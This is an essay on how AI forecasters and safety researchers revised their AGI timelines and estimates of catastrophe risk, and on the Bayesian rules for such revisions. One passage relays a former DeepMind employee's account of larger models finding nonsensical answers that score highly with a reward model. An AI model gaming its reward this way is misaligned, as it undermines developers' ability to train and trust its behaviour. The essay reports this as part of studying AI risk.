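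Barnett concluded from ChatGPT that language models could keep a long chain of reasoning coherent. He didn't credit it with major new abilities, and blamed his own ignorance for not realizing this earlier. He told a commenter that he had tried GPT-3 before but had never been good at finding the right prompt. He had also built a forecasting model that gave 2037, and had come to expect companies to spend far more on training. He had cut his estimate of how long regulation would delay AI from 20 years to between three and ten. That change alone could account for ten to seventeen years of his revision, and it concerns politics rather than AI's abilities. He had also seen almost everyone else move towards shorter timelines and thought he should too, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

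Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked together on the AI scenario *AI 2027*, have the longest records of dated forecasts. Kokotajlo's largest revision came years before ChatGPT. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, both inferred from probabilities he gave for 2040. By November 2020 it was about 2030, although that figure was for a "point of no return" and not for AGI. In 2022 he moved only from 2029 to 2027. In 2021 Lifland expected transformative AI around 2060, partly because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better than he and other forecasters had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

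The best-known revisions came later. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said he now expected AGI in 5 to 20 years. He had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had once thought was decades or centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years.

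| Who and when | Before | After | Capability evidence | Other people's views | Correction of an earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 | 2050 | Test results far above forecasts | | |
| Cotra, August 2022 | 2050 | 2040 | Larger models kept improving | Colleagues' arguments | Set the bar too high; underestimated computing per dollar |
| Barnett, December 2022 | Much later | 2047 | ChatGPT's reasoning | Almost everyone else was moving | Underrated existing models and future budgets; overrated delays |
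| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2029 | 2027 | No reason recorded | | |
| Hinton, May 2023 | 30–50 years or more | 5–20 years | Language models may learn better than brains | | |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Decades or centuries | Within 20 years | Rapid progress of language models | | |
| Lifland, January 2024 | 2050 | 2038 | Faster progress, such as GPT-4 | Perhaps Cotra's revision | |

The categories overlap, because a surprising test result is evidence about AI and also exposes a mistake in whatever forecast it contradicts. Cotra's colleagues gave her arguments she could check for herself, whereas Barnett was counting how many other people held a view. In their accounts, the two fullest, new systems explain only part of the revision. Both spent much of their space on errors they could have found without any new model. The shorter accounts may list fewer reasons only because they are shorter. Lifland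 admits that he forgets exactly why his views changed in the period up to January 2024.

The table also exaggerates how much people moved, because people who haven't changed their minds rarely post about it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers shorten their timelines, 10 lengthen them and 70 don't change them. If half of the 20 post about their timelines, and a tenth of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 18 posts will report shorter timelines, even though only a fifth of the researchers shortened theirs. Barnett's impression that almost everyone was updating may have come partly from a similarly skewed sample.

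There are a few records of people whose timelines changed little or not at all. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* reported hearing that timelines at MIRI hadn't changed much in five years, because AI had advanced about as fast as people there expected. This is hearsay, but it fits Kokotajlo's small revision in 2022. One reader commented on Barnett's post that playing with ChatGPT had not changed his median range of 2032 to 2042. Another still expected AGI much later than the typical LessWrong user did, with a significant chance that it would never come.

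### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can predict when something will happen. It combines their predictions into a community forecast and scores users on accuracy, but users don't bet money. Two of its questions are often confused because both are about the date of the first "general" AI.

The easier Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass four tests, including the mathematics part of a US college-entrance exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions and show expert knowledge in many fields. The dates below come from readers' comments on Metaculus at the time, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by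 2026*, and forum posts. The 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions on AGI.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | 2025 to January 2026 | October 2031 to 2033 |
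| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast for weakly general AI had already swung by more than a decade twice before 2022. It fell to 2032 soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, when few people had submitted forecasts, and then rose by fifteen years. One commenter wondered whether forecasters had become discouraged because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. The forecast for the harder question also drifted later through 2021. This puzzled the researcher Gwern, who thought 2021 had provided plenty of evidence that larger models would keep getting better.

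Both forecasts then fell steeply. Gwern placed the turning point for the harder question around December 2021, before the best-known papers of early 2022. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month. The commenter suggested that the fall might have started with news of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step.

Most of the movement in forecast dates came before ChatGPT. Between the spring and 31 October 2022, a month before its release, the date for weakly general AI moved about fourteen years closer, and the date for the harder question about seventeen. After that, the first moved roughly two or three years and the second seven to nine. AI Impacts' respondents, surveyed in the summer of 2022, still put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060.

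But counting years understates the change after ChatGPT, because the forecast dates were already closer and had less room to move. On the harder Metaculus question, the expected wait fell from about 35 years in spring 2022 to 17 or 18 in October, and then to between eight and ten the following spring. It roughly halved before ChatGPT and roughly halved again afterwards, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not start the fall, but forecasters kept revising at much the same proportional rate once those models were out.

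### The newcomers of April 2022

In April 2022 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved six years earlier, to 2036, and attributed the change to recent papers. One reader noticed that about 60 new forecasters had joined within a few days, raising the total by about 20%. The reader thought a wave of worried posts on LessWrong might have drawn them, and couldn't tell whether the new date reflected careful thought about the papers or people following the crowd. Over the month the number of forecasters grew from 284 to 354.

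The newcomers could have caused the fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 300 people had already answered, with a median of 2042, and that 60 newcomers all gave dates before 2036. The median of the 360 answers is at about the 180th, so it drops to 2036 if 120 of the original 300, or 40%, had also given dates before 2036. Half of the original group had dates before 2042, so 10% of them would need dates between 2036 and 2042. Forecasts on this question ranged over decades, so 10% is quite plausible.

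The result depends on the newcomers agreeing with one another. If a third of them had given dates after 2036, the original group could have had only about 3% of its answers between 2036 and 2042, and so small a share is much less likely in the middle of the range. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would increase the newcomers' influence. Composition change probably explains some of the fall, but it could explain all of it only if nearly everyone who joined that week expected AI soon.

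The same doubt applies to the rest of 2022. The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weakly general AI question in spring 2023, so more than half had joined since the previous April. If all the newcomers had given dates before 2027, the median would have been before 2027 whatever the original group thought. The reader who noticed the newcomers asked for a comparison between how far the old forecasters moved and where the new ones started. Metaculus records each user's past forecasts, so anyone with access to them could make that comparison.

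Conflicts between the community forecasts are another sign that they don't reflect one group's coherent view. In March 2023, the forecast on a separate Metaculus question put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about three and a half years after weakly general AI. But the two AGI questions put the more demanding general system, which a superintelligence should easily match, about eight years after weakly general AI. A commenter pointed out that these forecasts couldn't all be right. Different people answer different questions, and few users check that their answers are consistent.

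Other forecasters gave much later dates. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters in a four-month tournament on existential risk had a median of 2060 for an AI system whose required abilities fell between those in the two Metaculus questions. Metaculus users would presumably have put such a system between 2028 and 2040. The tournament's small group of AI experts gave 2046. By contrast, on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Skilled forecasters evidently disagreed by decades, so Metaculus shows when its own users changed their estimates but is a poor guide to what forecasters in general believed.

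Some people extrapolated from the fall in forecast dates. Under Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a commenter fitted a straight line to the forecasts for the harder question and found that the predicted date was coming closer by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only forecasts since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the two dates would match on 31 October 2023. Another reader objected that the result can depend on the choice of line, and that the same points also fitted one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch.

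The forecasts did flatten. In July 2026 the date for the harder question was October 2032, about where it had been in spring 2023. The date for weakly general AI had moved to August 2028, later than in 2023, which looks like growing pessimism but needn't be. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by January 2026, and January 2026 passes without it. She learns only that the earlier half of her distribution was wrong. Her new median is then the date that used to mark her 75% point, because half of the remaining probability lies on each side of it:

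P(by *t*, given not by 2026) = (F(*t*) − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, so F(*t*) = 0.75

Here F(*t*) is the probability she originally gave to the event happening by date *t*. Her median can become years later even if she hasn't changed her mind about how AI will develop.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both men signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

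Signers of the two letters didn't have to give a date or a probability, so a signature doesn't show that someone had revised an estimate. People with a p(doom) of 2% and 90% could both have signed the May statement in good conscience. The signatures show when well-known people were willing to publicly treat extinction as a serious possibility, but not how many had privately thought so for years.

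Most of the fall in Metaculus forecasts came before either letter. Chris_Leong posted the forecasts of about two and ten years on 24 March, two days after the date on the pause letter. The letters more obviously affected how people judged the world's response to AI, which matters for p(doom).

### Shorter timelines and lower risk

Some people expected AI sooner but became less worried. Looking back on 2023 in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, one commenter wrote that long timelines now seemed less likely but that his p(doom) had gone down. He was less worried because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, and because ChatGPT had made him much more optimistic that developers could train AI to behave reasonably in ordinary situations. He called the fall moderate, because the shorter timelines pushed his estimate up.

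Shorter timelines are consistent with a lower p(doom). If someone's chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 40% to 50% while her chance of doom given AGI falls from 30% to 20%, her chance of doom from AGI built by 2040 falls from 12% to 10%. A second commenter in the thread, who was joining the UK government's AI Safety Institute, lowered p(doom) from about 30% to 25% without changing timelines. This commenter had been surprised by how governments reacted to GPT-4's abilities, but mostly not by the abilities themselves.

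Kokotajlo, whose median was by then 2027, also became somewhat more hopeful in 2023. He cited the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio, the unexpectedly good reception of the pause letter, and OpenAI's acknowledgement that superintelligence might kill everyone. He had feared that large companies would dismiss the danger and governments would believe them until it was too late, which now seemed less likely to him. He considered the race between companies bad news but had already expected it. He still thought the world was heading for disaster by default, and said he was much less sure of his p(doom) than of his timelines.

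Others became more pessimistic that year. One reader who agreed with Kokotajlo that events were going better than expected said that his p(doom) had probably risen anyway. Much of his hope had rested on AI progress stalling below human level, or on companies and governments handling the risk unusually well, and he thought both had become less likely. The commenter on Barnett's post whose timelines hadn't moved was more worried after ChatGPT because he now thought developers might reach dangerous AI by extending language models, without first finding a safer method.

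A follow-up comment in the thread on 2023 challenged optimism about language models by quoting a former DeepMind employee's account of training Google's Gemini models. To teach a model what people like, developers often train a second model to predict human ratings, then reward the first for scoring well. According to the former employee, larger models had become better at finding nonsensical answers that scored highly, so the developers had to keep collecting new ratings. The commenter concluded that ChatGPT's good behaviour had taken more work than it appeared to, and that more powerful systems might need more work than anyone could do.

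These are a handful of people who volunteered their views on forums, so they can't show how safety researchers' views changed on average. But they saw the same events and changed their estimates of the danger in opposite directions. Such changes partly cancel in an average, which probably explains why the AI Impacts surveys found no rise in the probability of catastrophe to match the shorter timelines.

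### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

If every revision had been towards shorter timelines, one might suspect that the people involved could only move in one direction. Since then, however, several of them have lengthened their timelines and shortened them again. AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
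|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The gap between them shrank from 31 years to three by April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland moved. He says he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He moved again that December, when early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI did better than he expected on a test of research engineering.

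In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines. Kokotajlo's main reason in February was Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and being useful in practice. He suspected that it convinced him because he had already seen the gains from training ever-larger models slow down. Lifland made his change in July, after correcting errors in the team's model and accounting for evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

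Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted the year its writers considered most likely, the mode of their distribution rather than its median. Because timelines have a long tail of late dates, the median usually falls later than the mode. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with the new median and reported the difference as a delay.

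Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, also lengthened his timelines in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He relied heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. That length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress had sped up, but Greenblatt had thought an even larger jump quite likely, so he moved his timelines later. Someone who had expected a slowdown could have shortened their timelines in response to the same measurements.

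His record also shows how imprecise these numbers are. He later said that his median at the start of 2025 had been about January 2032, a year earlier than the post implied, and that he had partly reconstructed that figure. Commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then decided after more thought that he was close to Lifland, and said his views weren't very stable. A one-year revision by a single person may therefore be just noise.

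The next change of direction came in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its main milestone was an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

By August 2026 the group was using three ways to forecast the milestone, based on the length of tasks AI could do, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three independently gave him nearly the same answer. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Kokotajlo had also set one input partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.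 Because one person applied all three methods, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three people who had never compared notes.

In August the group also began forecasting on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Until then the forecasters hadn't settled whether to allow for government intervention, and some had assumed there would be none. Anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

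The largest recent move came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that every member of the group thought AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that such AI would exist before 2029. The group's main evidence was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group published quickly because of the urgency and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

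## What shared evidence should do to a careful reasoner's estimates

All the members of the AI Futures Project changed their estimates in the same direction after reading a METR estimate. They work together, so some of that agreement may come from talking to one another. But people who had never met would also change their estimates in the same direction if they accepted the same evidence, and we can use probability theory to calculate by how much.

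### One release, three judges

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, then needs only one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose three judges who never speak to one another put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30% respectively. A company releases a new model, and each judge decides that its abilities are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

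| Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 9 to 7 | 56% |

All three judges' estimates rise without any herding. The gap between the lowest and the highest grows from 28 percentage points to about 50, even though the judges agree completely about what the release means. The gap shrinks near the top of the scale, where judges who start at 70% and 90% end up at 88% and 96%. These examples use a likelihood ratio of three, the same ratio that Cotra worked out for her 2022 revision.

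The judges don't have to agree on the ratio. Take the claim that AGI will arrive within twenty years, with GPT-4's result on the bar exam as evidence. One judge thinks a language model would have a 90% chance of doing that well by 2023 if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 3. Another thinks bar exams mostly reward memory, so a model would probably pass either way, and puts the chances at 90% and 80%. Her ratio is only about 1.1, so if she starts at 10%, she moves to 11%. Anyone who was already sure that GPT-4 would be about this good should hardly change their estimate.

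*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If safety researchers are similar, they make too much of each week's demo and too little of the rare informative release.

### How the same news can push people apart

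Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and move their estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new chatbot threatens its users, and both people start with a p(doom) of 10%. The first thinks such a failure has a 60% chance of happening in worlds where nobody can control advanced AI and a 20% chance in worlds where somebody can. She therefore considers the failure three times as likely if nobody can control advanced AI, and moves to 25%. The second thinks that early, embarrassing failures persuade companies and governments to be careful, and that doomed worlds would look calm until it was too late. He puts the chances at 30% and 60%, which makes the failure half as likely in doomed worlds, and moves to about 5%.

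The second judge must also accept that a well-behaved chatbot would have made him more worried. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. That position is inconsistent, because if seeing something would raise an estimate, failing to see it has to lower the estimate, if only slightly.

People took the public alarm of 2023 as evidence both for and against doom. Carlsmith suggests that the rest of the world starting to agree could be evidence for doom that a person has absorbed without noticing. He also says that the world's sympathy surprised some very worried people and made them more optimistic. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, a LessWrong post about gradual changes of mind, reported moving their median timeline from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035,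 while their p(doom) fell slightly "from seeing everyone else finally freaking out". Carlsmith's reader can take the experts' fear as a sign that the arguments are good, but the commenter, who presumably already accepted the arguments, took it as a sign that someone may act on them.

### How much a shorter timeline adds to the risk

A researcher's p(doom) is the probability that AI arrives by a deadline multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly bears directly on only the first probability. Suppose she keeps the second at 20% and sees evidence that multiplies her odds of arrival by about 3.5. Over the next twenty years, her probability of arrival might go from 30% to 60%, which doubles her p(doom) from 6% to 12%. Over the whole century, evidence of the same strength might take her probability of arrival from 90% to 97%, which raises her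 p(doom) from 18% to 19.4%. Two people who agree about everything could therefore say, respectively, that the risk doubled in 2023 and that it barely changed, because they had different deadlines in mind.

The chance of catastrophe given arrival may change too, if early AI is more dangerous than late AI. Suppose the researcher thinks the risk is 30% if AI arrives before 2035 and 15% if it arrives later. At first she thinks that if AI arrives this century, there is a 20% chance it will arrive before 2035, so her conditional risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%. After a series of impressive releases, she raises that 20% to 60%, and her conditional risk rises to 24%. Her p(doom) for the century goes from 16% to 23%, even though she has learned nothing about how dangerous AI would be at any given date. If her conditional risk had stayed at 18%, her p(doom) would have risen to only 17.5%.

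In one example, Carlsmith assumes that shorter timelines raise risk. He imagines someone whose p(doom) is 20% if GPT-6 turns out "scary smart" and 10% if it doesn't, partly because a very capable GPT-6 would mean shorter timelines. How much shorter timelines should raise risk estimates depends on what would make AI safe. If that takes decades of research, early arrival is much worse than late arrival. If researchers can only learn to control advanced AI by working on something close to it, extra years beforehand don't help much.

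The people at the 2026 summit seem to have been divided or lukewarm on whether AGI's arrival date affects the risk. Most of them expected AGI in the 2030s and were estimating risk by 2100, so nearly all of them must have put the probability of AGI arriving by then close to 1. The weak correlation between their dates and their risk estimates therefore mostly reflects how much they thought the date mattered.

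### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

Someone who expects to learn something tomorrow can say today what each possible discovery would do to her estimate. Those possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, have to average out to the estimate she holds now:

P(doom) = P(news) × P(doom given news) + P(no news) × P(doom given no news)

In another version of Carlsmith's example, a reasoner gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart. She would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 18% instead, because from a distance she imagines being only at 20% after a frightening GPT-6, somebody can exploit her. She would agree now that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. If it is, she will be at 50% and will have to sell the ticket for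 $20 less than the $50 she then thinks it is worth.

Under this rule, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called conservation of expected evidence, a rational person can sometimes predict which way she will move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that she is about to become more confident. The likely rise of one point is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall of 99 points. Carlsmith finds the mistaken view that she can never predict the direction in Scott Alexander's writing and in some of Yudkowsky's public comments, though not in Yudkowsky's original discussion of the rule.

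Lopsided bets like this are common in forecasting. Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that they explain why good forecasters so often move steadily in one direction, and that questions about whether something will happen by a certain date are typically lopsided in this way. For example, each year without transformative AI should slightly lower the probability that it will arrive by 2036, while its sudden arrival would raise that probability to 100%. Cotra's estimate for 2036 more than doubled in two years in which no such AI arrived. The passage of time alone would have lowered it, so new evidence or the correction of old mistakes must have raised it.

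The rule also limits how far anyone can expect to rise. Suppose someone at 1% thinks there is some chance *q* that she will one day reach 10%. On the day she gets there, the rule applies again, so her estimates from then on must average 10%. Those futures contribute *q* × 10% to an overall average of 1%, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero, so *q* is at most one in ten. In general, for an estimate *p* and a multiple *k*:

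*q* × *kp* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 1/*k*

Nobody should give her own estimate more than a 50% chance of ever doubling. This limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of one in five million for AI doom. If someone with that estimate moves to 1% after seeing GPT-6, her estimate has risen by a factor of 50,000. She should have given that rise at most a one in 50,000 chance, yet she may well have thought an impressive GPT-6 quite likely. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk makes much sense.) The limit also applies to very high estimates. Someone at 99.99%, the figure Axios lists for Yampolskiy, should be at least 99% sure that her estimate will never drop to 99%.

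These limits apply to one person's possible futures, not to how many people can double their estimates at once. If a thousand judges with estimates of 5% are all waiting for the same release, they can all reasonably move to 10% afterwards, as long as each had given that at most an even chance beforehand. If each were waiting for a different, unrelated piece of news, at most about half should ever double. So a whole field that becomes more worried after one release has received one piece of bad news, and its members may all have reasoned well before and after it.

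### Carlsmith's gut

Carlsmith doubts that he was reasoning this well. When someone from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first told him about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later came to accept the arguments, but never felt them. A few years after the picnic, when he was working late at the institute, a man there answered "whirling knives" when Carlsmith asked him how to picture AI killing everyone.

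He had expected language models to improve quickly, so the latest ones shouldn't have surprised him, but when he tried them he felt surprised anyway. He gives a clearer example from April 2023, when researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. As he read the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that somebody would soon build such a thing. He hadn't learned anything new, and his intuitions were only catching up with what he already believed.

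If this happened to many people when ChatGPT came out, it would explain a sudden shift across the field without herding and with very little new evidence. They would all have tried the same chatbot in the same month and finally taken in arguments they had accepted years before. Their later estimates might well be better than their earlier ones, but the shift would have happened when it did more because language models had become easy to try than because new evidence had arrived.

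Carlsmith's estimate had a related problem. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that somebody would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built (5% / 65%). But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon after the report came out, he more than doubled his estimate of the probability of doom.

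Shorter timelines alone can't explain the doubling. Even if he had become certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, his p(doom) would only have risen to about 8%. To get above 10%, he had to raise his estimate of how dangerous such AI would be. By the rule above, in 2021 he should have given such a doubling less than an even chance. He asks whether he saw enough worrying evidence between the two estimates and answers "maybe", but thinks it more useful to admit that the old number was wrong.

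Others have made corrections of this kind. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* attributes most of a year's increase to a change of method. Its writer had been adjusting an initial estimate with likelihood ratios, and concluded that doing this incorrectly had lowered the estimated risk by more than a factor of ten. People can't plan for discovering their own mistakes, so it would be silly to keep a bad estimate just to look consistent. But an outsider who sees the number rise should know that most of the increase didn't come from new evidence about the world.

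It isn't obvious that people should trust their future gut reactions. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith considers whether to trust such reactions a judgement call, and he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He applies this in both directions, so if he meets AGI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as a sign that he had been too worried.

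One reader of the essay pointed out that people can reason only from what they have now, and that nobody really has a probability for every belief in every possible future. Asking "how would I feel if I saw this?" can still bring out reasons that a person has and isn't using. It works less well for extreme probabilities. Carlsmith imagines being asked for the chance that the next president is a potato, saying one in 10⁵⁰, and then changing it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, this change of mind is wildly improbable, but it only shows that the first number meant very little.

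### When worry should grow

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as reassuring signs appear. If she keeps becoming more worried, her original estimate may have been flawed. But he describes an exception that fits many views about AI, using examples from Katja Grace of AI Impacts.

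You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. You also think there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise your probability of dying to 10%. You can therefore predict that you will probably become more afraid of dying, even though you will still think it is unlikely.

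If someone thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and would then carry a small risk of disaster, each year of rapid progress should raise her estimate of the chance of disaster, because it makes AGI more likely to arrive. Her estimate should later fall if AGI arrives and turns out to be safe. This pattern holds only if she can't tell in advance how dangerous AGI will be. If experiments on today's models reveal much about how dangerous later ones will be, reassuring results could lower her estimate long before AGI arrives.

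Growing more certain that AGI is coming can also raise p(doom) only so far. In the waterfall example, becoming certain of the waterfall divides the estimate by the earlier 80% probability of one, which raises it from 8% to 10%. Likewise, becoming certain of AGI raises p(doom) by at most a ninth for someone who began with a 90% chance of AGI, and at most doubles it for someone who began with 50%. Anyone whose p(doom) went from 5% to 30% in 2023 needs a further reason, such as evidence that AGI is more dangerous than they thought or a recognition that 5% was too low.

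### "Just update all the way"

When people become steadily more worried over several years, others sometimes advise them to work out where their views will end up and adopt those views now. Carlsmith quotes a tweet by Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, telling people to "just update all the way, bro". Carlsmith worries that someone who takes this literally, and has watched a candidate's chance of winning climb to 95%, will jump to 100%.

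*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a case in which the advice fails. Suppose AGI is ten years away and will destroy humanity unless somebody first solves the problem of making AI safe. There is a 50% chance of a solution in that time, and it is equally likely to come in any of the ten years. After one year without a solution, the chance of doom rises to 53%. After five years it is 67%, and after nine it is 91%. Each increase is correct, because each year there was some chance of a solution that would have taken the estimate to zero. Someone who noticed the trend in the first few years and jumped to 100% would be ignoring the chance that a solution might still come.

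The same post accepts that the advice is sometimes right. If a person had one specific reason to think that dangerous AI was impossible and that reason fails, she shouldn't change her estimate a few percentage points at a time while she looks for a new one. The commenter whose median moved from 2050 to the early 2030s had once given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as they grew. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were evidence against that. The last "trip wire", as the commenter called it, was Minerva, a 2022 Google model that did surprisingly well on mathematics problems.

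Another commenter pointed out that a steady trend can mean that a person has already raised an estimate too far. Suppose ten people tell you, one after another, that they have started to believe a claim in a technical field you can't judge for yourself. You treat each announcement as modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If you began at 10%, you end up at 87%, because the ten ratios multiply to about 58. But if all ten people had read the same paper, and the paper deserved a ratio of 3, you should have stopped at 25%. When you notice the trend, you should then lower your estimate to 25%. Since people in AI safety hear a great deal about one another's changes of mind, this mistake seems at least as likely as moving too slowly. A person can't tell from the trend alone which mistake she is making, so she has to look at where the evidence came from.

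### Testing for too much movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule about expected values into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence anyone saw. They measure how much a person changes her mind by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero when she is sure. For a rational person, the two must match on average:

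expected sum of (change in *p*)² = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

A careful reasoner who changes her estimates should, on average, become more certain. If her probability for a claim moves from *p* to *p*′, and uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*), then the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). That difference averages zero because her expected next estimate is her present one, so her uncertainty should fall, on average, by the average squared change.

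Their simplest example is a person who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average of the last column is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. The average would be the same whatever evidence she learned the answer from.

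Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second. Sports bettors did better as a group, since prices on the Betfair exchange moved only about 5% too much. In the economists' simple models, estimates tend to move too much when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little when they underreact or cling to their first opinion.

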